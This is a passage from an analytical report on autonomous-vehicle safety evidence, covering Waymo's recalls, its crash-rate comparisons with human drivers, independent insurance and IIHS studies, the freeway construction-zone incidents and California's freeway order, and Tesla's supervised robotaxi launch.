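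Waymo paused service in San Antonio and in May recalled 3,791 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. According to the recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As a temporary fix, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions, updated its maps and limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. It was still working on a permanent fix when NHTSA posted the recall.

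The rain example in Favarò and colleagues' paper had described this type of risk a year earlier. Waymo fixed the problem partly by narrowing the operating domain, which can reduce a risk quickly without teaching the car to handle it. Supervised driving would have revealed the fault only if staff had encountered a similar flood and then run a counterfactual simulation of it.

### The San Francisco power cut

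A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out and added to the gridlock. The company suspended service that evening.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the power outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Weeks earlier, Waymo had announced that its remote assistance had passed an audit by TÜV SÜD.

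Hundreds of cars can block streets if they all send requests to remote workers at once, even though a single request causes little trouble. Average stopping rates can hide this problem because they do not show how many cars will stop at the same time. To find it in advance, Waymo would have needed to simulate a citywide outage with its full fleet and a realistic number of remote workers.

Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reported that California regulators had begun investigating the stalls. Waymo updated its software so its cars could recognize a large outage and proceed more decisively, with less need for confirmation. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025).

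### Police hand signals

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they might not stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A second recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had first opened a service without safety drivers to the public about six years earlier.

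## Waymo's crash record without a driver

Without a safety driver, a car's crash record reflects the software's driving alone. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven enough rider-only miles to compare its cars with human drivers for most kinds of crash. The company, a reinsurer and an independent research institute have each made this comparison and found that Waymo's cars crash less often, but the size of the difference depends on what they counted.

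### Making the records comparable

Robotaxi companies report minor crashes that human drivers usually do not. Until June 2025, NHTSA required the companies to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. People seldom report bumps that small to the police, and police records are the main source of data on human crashes.

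Waymo therefore compares outcomes that are recorded reasonably well in both datasets: crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. For serious injuries, it requests police reports on its own crashes, because the human figures also rely on how police graded the injuries.

The human benchmark comes from state crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits it to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so these results don't measure freeway safety. In October 2024, the company also began weighting the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city. They are also generally higher late at night,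 but the benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

The two rates also have to use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so its rate is comparable to the 3.3. Comparing it to the 1.9 would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

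Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so unlike Cruise in its comparison, it does not have to judge its own responsibility. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data would not include that car either. If a stopped Waymo led two other drivers to hit each other, the collision would not appear in Waymo's comparison.

The last adjustment Waymo makes is to raise the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

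### From counts to a percentage

Through June 2026, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers was 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven, that gives an expected count of:

3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes

Waymo's cars had about 182. That is 18% of the expected number, or 82% fewer.

The number of crashes depends partly on chance. If crashes occur independently, a count of 182 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 157 to 210 over the same distance. Compared with 1,023, that range represents about 79% to 85% fewer crashes, which is the 95% confidence interval. The benchmark adds almost no uncertainty of this kind because it is based on billions of miles of human driving.

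The estimated reduction depends on Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the expected count would have been about 696 instead of 1,023, and the reduction would have been 74%, which is outside the confidence interval. The correction is also a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. In September, Waymo (2026) called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, based on the difference between 1,023 and 182. About 330 of those 841 depend on the correction, so 841 is not a minimum, although the reduction is large either way.

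### From 7 million miles to 271 million

In December 2023, Waymo employees published the first of these comparisons to cover several million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2023) analyzed 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. They also had 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

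These figures replace the reductions of 85% and 57% that Waymo (2023) first announced. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars had about four, so a single crash could change the result by five percentage points. The confidence interval, calculated by the same method as above, ran from about 49% to 95%.

Waymo's cars drove 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024 and had 13 crashes that set off an airbag, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78 such crashes over the same distance.

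In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This was also the first time Waymo had driven far enough to report a statistically significant reduction in serious-injury crashes.

That June, Waymo added serious-injury crashes to its public data site and removed police-reported crashes, for which the first study had found a smaller reduction. It explained that California's police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The police-reported results could still be downloaded, but the site no longer displayed them.

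By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles. Waymo reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Three months later, at 271.3 million miles, the first figure was 95% and the other two were still 82%. Waymo changed its methods over time, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% as the mileage has grown 38-fold, and the main effect of the extra miles has been to make the estimate more certain.

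The serious-injury result is based on three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get a police report in time, so the true count could be slightly higher. Three more serious-injury crashes would still leave the reduction at about 90%.

### Differences between cities

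The injury results vary widely by city:

| City | Miles without a driver | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

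Waymo's own rate is fairly similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71, so it explains most of the variation in the last column. Waymo estimates that the human driving its cars replace leads to injuries more than three times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the cars themselves do not drive much better in San Francisco.

Atlanta's result is based on about seven injury crashes, compared with the 56 expected from the benchmark. The confidence interval for the reduction is about 74% to 95%, so the reduction is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo's cars there also had two airbag crashes, compared with an expected 24. The city's mileage is still too low to draw conclusions about serious injuries, as the rule of three showed.

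### Which crashes the cars avoid

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| No other road user involved | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
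| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. In the Phoenix simulations from 2019, safety drivers had prevented collisions at an angle more often than any other type, so the software's ability to avoid crashes without a driver was most in doubt at intersections.

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The table does not show how often the Waymo hit the other vehicle and how often it was hit.

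The largest gap in Waymo's record is that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, so a system that caused few injuries but many deaths would not look safe. For fatal crashes, Waymo cites simulations of real ones around Chandler. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These simulations make a lower death rate plausible, but unlike the crash counts, they depend on Waymo's models.

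### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's benchmark is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects in its title that this standard is too low.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Professional drivers might be a closer match for a taxi service, but good public data on them is scarce. Chen and Shladover compared estimates for San Francisco's ride-hail drivers that ranged from 15.5 to 50.5 crashes per million miles.

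The average driver is a sensible benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city. It is less useful for judging Waymo's removal of safety drivers, because it does not show whether the cars would have had even fewer crashes with a trained safety driver supervising them.

### What insurance claims add

In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared third-party liability insurance claims instead of crash reports. Other people make these claims for damage or injuries they blame on the insured driver.

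Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records. Someone with a damaged car or an injury has a financial reason to file a claim, whether or not the police came. Claims also partly reflect who was responsible. If a driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts in Waymo's crash statistics but would not normally lead to a successful claim against Waymo.

Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to Jang. That was 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

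The larger study also compared Waymo with a stricter benchmark, cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of its advantage.

Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. By the method used above, they are consistent with a reduction of about 71% to 99% from the 25 expected. Waymo also helped with the study, so it is a better check on the police data than on the company.

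### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, published a more independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the reports that all robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They were left with 736 crashes after dropping cases in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred.

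Waymo raises the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues lowered the robotaxi figures. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted any crash that set off an airbag. They judged that a crash would probably have gone unreported if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

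Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this criterion. Waymo's cars were in 64 of them while driving without a safety driver, over about 50 million miles. That crash rate was 68% lower than the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The researchers also separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In most of the rear-end injury crashes in Waymo's data, therefore, someone else probably hit the Waymo.

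IIHS's results for individual cities differ more from Waymo's. IIHS reported that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

San Francisco's 35% is not directly comparable with the 90% in Waymo's data, because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes, while IIHS also counted property damage. If Californians report few minor crashes to the police, the human rate in the IIHS study is too low. Teoh and colleagues also used the whole urbanized area as their benchmark and did not weight it toward the busier streets where Waymo drives most. Both differences would make Waymo look worse in San Francisco, but they may not explain the whole gap.

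The reasonable-person test is subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would take many errors to erase a 68% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 136 Waymo crashes for the rates to be equal.

The study's dependence on Waymo, which wrote the descriptions of its crashes and supplied the mileage, is harder to remove. No federal rule requires companies to publish how far their cars drive without a safety driver. Waymo does so voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company. They also wrote that reading every report by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data could not support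 continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among robotaxi crashes with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method does not require mileage, so it can include companies that do not publish theirs, but it cannot show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people.

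The comparison used 828 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which up to 576 happened without a safety driver. A language model was used to assign each crash to a category in the federal data, based on the company's description of the crash. Jang then repeated the analysis with several definitions of a serious or reportable crash, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

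Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. Both results fit the large reductions that Waymo found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

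Robotaxis rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The result was similar when Jang left out Waymo, although the smaller sample made it much less certain.

The language model's crash types matched the federal report's coded fields only 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors made the difference look smaller than it was. For turns across traffic, the coded fields could not confirm the result under every assumption.

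The companies' wording also led to errors by the model. The coded fields showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end result. The IIHS researchers may have been less easily misled, but they were reading the same kind of text.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless crashes happened with nobody in the robotaxi, which lowered the injury rate. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving robotaxis injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with someone inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

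Some of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes may come from taxis driving empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. That benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving. Empty taxis cannot be the main cause, however, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

### When the evidence became available

The comparison over 7.1 million miles came out more than three years after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, and four months after California's vote on paid rides in San Francisco. There was no significant result for serious injuries until 2025. Waymo could not have used any of this evidence when it first removed safety drivers, because the data came from cars already driving without them. Even when the Phoenix service opened to the public, the company had only 74,000 driverless miles, too few to measure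 an injury rate, so it had to rely on simulation, staged tests and supervised driving.

Waymo removed its safety drivers in Miami in November 2025. By the end of that year, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver in four other metropolitan areas. Its record over those miles was strong evidence that its system could drive more safely than people in ordinary city traffic, although the evidence came from other streets and partly from older software.

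Waymo describes its crash record as a check, after deployment, on whether its methods for approving software are working, not as the test for a release. The good results are a reason to trust those methods more in the next city. They are not evidence that another company's system is safe, and that company would have to remove its own safety drivers before it could have a comparable record.

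## Waymo on freeways, and the order to leave them

Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, so its strong record on city streets was not evidence that its cars were ready for faster roads. The company treated freeways as a separate step, starting again with safety drivers, then offering rides to employees and later to the public. Public freeway rides began on November 12, 2025. A year later, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere too.

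### From test drives to public rides

Waymo tested on freeways with people at the wheel long before it carried passengers there. The company decided to do without a human driver because of a 2012 system built for freeways. In 2018, observers near Phoenix saw a Waymo van abandon a freeway merge.

High speeds make freeways harder for driverless cars. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost five times as much of it at 65 mph as at 30 mph, and has to recognize hazards from much farther away. Stopping in response to a problem is also riskier when the traffic behind is moving fast. Waymo's cars are designed to leave the freeway if they need to pull over and find a safe spot on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

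In 2024 Waymo began rider-only freeway trips for its employees. The public service started in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and was the first in the United States to offer fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It ran around the clock, at speeds up to the speed limit. Waymo first offered the rides to customers who had signed up to try new features, then gradually added others.

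Miami had freeway rides by May 2026 and Austin by November. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted five areas with freeway service out of 13. Atlanta, which Waymo had named at the launch as one of the next cities, was not one of the five.

The timing of the freeway launch was largely up to Waymo. California's DMV had approved the company for roads with speed limits up to 65 mph more than two years earlier, and Arizona did not review companies' evidence. The DMV's newer rules would probably not have delayed the launch either, because Waymo already had far more freeway miles than they require for expanding an operating domain.

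### What Waymo cited

Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* said the company had driven "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests in the three launch areas. It also cited comprehensive testing, operational preparation, and work with safety officials, including highway police. The cars used the same software and sensors as in the city. Insurance Journal reported that Waymo also used closed-course tests and simulation to prepare them for "rare" and "inevitable" freeway conditions.

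Waymo relied on staged tests because critical events are rarer on freeways. Freeways have no pedestrians crossing and no left turns across traffic, so a car can drive a long way without meeting anything difficult. If a car encounters a hazard once every 500,000 miles, for example, five million miles will include only about ten cases. Engineers can stage or simulate that hazard thousands of times, at different speeds and positions.

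This reasoning is sound, but staged tests cover only the hazards that engineers have thought of. In San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, supervised driving had revealed many conflicts that Waymo's test scenarios missed. Conflicts are rarer per mile on freeways, which makes staged tests necessary but also gives engineers fewer chances to discover hazards that the tests omit.

Outsiders could not judge how well Waymo had dealt with this problem. The launch announcement did not give:

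- the exact freeway mileage, or how much of it was without a safety driver
- a crash rate on freeways, or a human benchmark to compare it with
- the number of staged and simulated freeway scenarios, and how the cars did in them
- the number of lane closures, emergency scenes and similar situations the cars had encountered.

The collision avoidance results that Waymo published in 2022 cover roads with speed limits up to 30 mph, which excludes freeways. A background paper from the California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving in the state at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but that total combines freeways with all other roads.

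Even if "millions" meant ten million freeway miles, the rate of serious crashes would remain uncertain. By the rule of three, ten million miles without a serious-injury crash would exclude only rates above 0.3 per million miles, which is three times the human rate on surface streets in Phoenix.

### The first construction-zone incidents

The first problems described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June 2026, came five months after the launch. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone on the freeway. Five more such events happened in Phoenix on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures.

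Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews problems with cars in service, began meeting about the incidents on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars and staff handled closures. According to American Bazaar (2026), the restriction applied only to Phoenix, so cars elsewhere kept using freeways.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones and into lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere. According to its recall report, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both.

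In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, while in the Bay Area they were already on the freeway and passed through a line of cones. A fix for closed ramps would not necessarily have prevented the Bay Area incidents. The count of 13 incidents may be incomplete, because Waymo said its committee had considered "these and other events" when it suspended freeway driving.

### The June recall

On June 1 the Waymo Safety Board asked for more information on how the cars performed around construction. A week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, all of those able to drive on freeways without a safety driver. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Waymo stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators itself.

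Waymo began installing new software on June 16, and every affected car had it by June 29. In an amended report to NHTSA on July 2, the company said the update made four changes:

- The cars were better at recognizing freeway construction zones.
- They gave construction zones more suitable priority over other hazards.
- They slowed down if they detected that they might be in a construction zone.
- In that situation, they also responded better to emergency vehicles.

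Waymo's staff also got better at identifying planned closures before a car reached them, and its remote workers could do more to help a car that had entered one. These measures are useful because they don't depend on the software recognizing every cone and sign. But knowing about planned closures doesn't help if police or road crews close a lane at short notice.

According to the amended report, freeway driving "began to resume" on June 25, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo started with a few cars, or with trips for employees, before restoring the public service. Either way, the pause was short compared with the year or more Waymo had spent on employee trips before the launch.

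### Route 101 and Interstate 280

The fix did not stop the incursions. Rivers reports that Waymo told NHTSA in November about eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The rate per mile could have fallen if Waymo drove more freeway miles in the fall, but nobody outside the company can tell without the mileage.

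The DMV singled out two incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars move slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video of the encounter showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

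As described, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone. It may not have helped on Interstate 280 because a traffic break can happen on an open road with no cones or signs. Waymo's cars presumably had other software for emergency vehicles, but it did not keep this car behind the police.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Unlike the June recall, both included cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system. The freeway recall concerned "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

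The other recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Waymo's problem with stopped school buses, like its problem with freeway construction, returned after a software update. In November NHTSA also began examining whether the 2025 school bus update had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

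### California's order

The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits on November 11, and the restriction became public six days later. It bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. The department found that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the finding was based on Waymo's cars repeatedly entering construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The spokesperson added that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to incidents on May 18.

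That history probably mattered as much as the incidents themselves. In May, Waymo had voluntarily taken its cars off freeways, found causes, changed the software and returned. After the same kind of incident happened again, the DMV no longer let the company make the decision to return.

The DMV's order was narrower than its 2023 order against Cruise, which suspended driverless operation on all roads. Waymo could continue its service on surface streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

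The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt. In November 2026 it intervened because of a series of incidents that involved no collisions. Three years earlier, the California Public Utilities Commission had dismissed San Francisco's incident reports as anecdotes.

### "No injuries or collisions"

Waymo replied that the recent encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". The company said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and that it was working with California officials to resume freeway driving. Potter reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

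Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents in the November recall, but this is weak evidence that the incursions were harmless. If each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The record therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk nearly that high. The true risk may be much lower, but 11 incidents are too few to show it. This calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent. If several cars entered the same closure within minutes of each other, they faced much the same conditions, and the evidence is even weaker.

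A car that enters a closed lane could also seriously injure workers, who are on foot and rely on the closure to keep traffic out. A low collision rate on ordinary roads is little evidence that these workers are safe, and Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes does not cover freeways.

"Largely isolated" is harder to defend. The two freeway recalls list 24 incidents in at least two metropolitan areas, counting each of the seven cars in May as a separate incident. The incidents may have been rare relative to the number of freeway trips, which Waymo did not publish, but the underlying faults recurred.

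### What the evidence before the launch missed

Waymo had prepared for hazards too rare to study on the road, but construction zones are common and predictable. Crews announce many closures in advance and mark them with signs and cones, which engineers can also set out on a closed course without endangering anyone. Waymo also had an early warning in January 2023, when one of its cars drove into a construction site on a slower road in San Francisco.

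One possible explanation is that Waymo's main safety tests check for collisions. A car that drives along an empty closed lane can pass such a test if it hits nothing, and so can a car that blocks a fire truck. Waymo's release criterion for the rules of the road could catch this fault, but the company does not publish its scores.

The software may also have handled each hazard well on its own but chosen badly when it faced two at once. Waymo's explanation that the cars gave too much priority to "other freeway hazards" suggests this. Moving away from a hazard is usually right, unless it takes the car into an area closed off by cones. To find this fault, a test has to include both the hazard and the closure. Waymo's hazard analysis is meant to identify such combinations.

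Mileage was also a poor measure of readiness for this problem, because a car can drive a million miles on open freeways without encountering a closure. A better measure is how many closures the cars encounter and how many they handle correctly. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error, at many different sites, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet.

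Different sites are needed because the incidents clustered. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. A human driver who misreads a closure puts one car in the wrong lane, but if Waymo's software misreads it, every Waymo that reaches the closure may make the same mistake until someone intervenes. During the employee stage, fewer cars were on the freeway, so the same weakness would have caused fewer incidents and been easier to miss.

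The chronology in the June recall begins in April 2026, so it is unclear whether any cars entered closed lanes during that stage. If any did, Waymo used poor judgment by launching despite knowing about the problem. Otherwise, more than a year of employee trips was not enough to reveal it.

### A person back in the seat

The DMV's restriction applies only to driverless cars. Waymo is still testing on freeways with its autonomous specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Its freeway cars therefore have a person behind the wheel again, while its passengers still ride in driverless cars on surface streets. Some trips will be longer because the cars have to avoid freeways.

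To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The department will review the corrective measures and decide whether driverless service can resume. The published conditions don't specify a number of miles or closures, or a maximum error rate, so the DMV will have to judge how much evidence is enough.

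The supervised tests can supply some of that evidence if Waymo counts a takeover at the edge of a closure as a failure even when the car would not have hit anything. Simulation and staged closures can add variety, but Waymo had used both before the launch, and in June it again had a fix it considered ready. Results from closures that engineers did not use to develop the new software would be more convincing.

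In mid-November neither Waymo nor the DMV had given a date for driverless cars to return to freeways, and at the end of the month the freeway recall still had no final remedy. California's order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo itself chose to pause and could resume before the DMV is satisfied.

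## Tesla's launch with safety monitors, June 2025 to January 2026

Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, a few months before Waymo began carrying the public on freeways. The driver's seat was normally empty, but a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat. Until January 22, 2026, Tesla kept a monitor in every car that carried the public.

### The Austin launch

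The cars were Model Y SUVs running a version of Full Self-Driving, the software Tesla sells to its customers. Tesla limited the service's hours and area and invited the first riders, many of whom promoted the company or its stock online. The service started with about a dozen cars, according to EVXL's *Tesla Faces Regulatory Delays for Robotaxi Launch in California* (2025). By late July the cars had driven about 7,000 miles, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Redacts Robotaxi Crash Details as Regulators Step Up Review*. Texas regulated such services lightly, so the decision to launch was largely Tesla's.

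The monitor could press a button to stop the car or ask remote staff for help, but could not swerve around a hazard or drive a stuck car out of the way. For trips on highways, where stopping suddenly in a lane is dangerous, Tesla reportedly moved the monitor to the driver's seat, which made that person a safety driver with full control of the car.

It is not always clear where the monitor was sitting. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places monitors behind the wheel in two Austin crashes, but Tesla's reports on those crashes mention only that a monitor was present.

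### A driver in every Bay Area car

At the end of July, Tesla started a second service, in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a person behind the wheel of every car. Tesla also used the name "robotaxi" for this service, but according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*, California treats it as a chauffeur service whose drivers use driver-assistance software.

Tesla held two relevant California permits at the time. It had held a DMV permit to test automated cars with a safety driver since 2014, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. It also held a charter carrier permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which lets a company carry passengers in ordinary cars with drivers. Tesla had none of the DMV's permits for driverless testing or deployment, and none of the commission's permits for carrying passengers in automated cars. San Jose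 Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver* quotes the commission as saying Tesla had not applied for its approval.

Tesla's legal position appears to have changed little since then. A footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still bases the Bay Area service on the charter permit. In December 2026 Tesla was not on the commission's list of companies with permits for automated passenger service, according to an AI-written news item by 洗车日 (2026), *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*.

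Tesla's executives said the company used human drivers because of regulation. In July 2025 Musk wrote that it was "waiting on regulatory approvals" for the Bay Area, but EVXL found that it had no application on file. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said the person was in the driver's seat "due to the regulations". California requires permits for driverless cars, but that does not explain why Tesla had not applied. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said of Tesla that "regulators are ready, and they are not", according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

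By October Tesla had driven more than a million miles in the Bay Area service, yet it reported no automated test miles to California for the sixth year in a row. Tesla evidently did not treat the service as a test of an automated driving system, so those miles probably would not count toward the 50,000 supervised test miles that California now requires before a company can apply to test without a driver. An official at the commission confirmed to Electrek (2026) that its reporting rules for automated vehicles do not cover the service either.

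### What Tesla offered as evidence

Tesla's main public evidence came from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Elluswamy said in October 2025 that they had driven 6 billion miles with it, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

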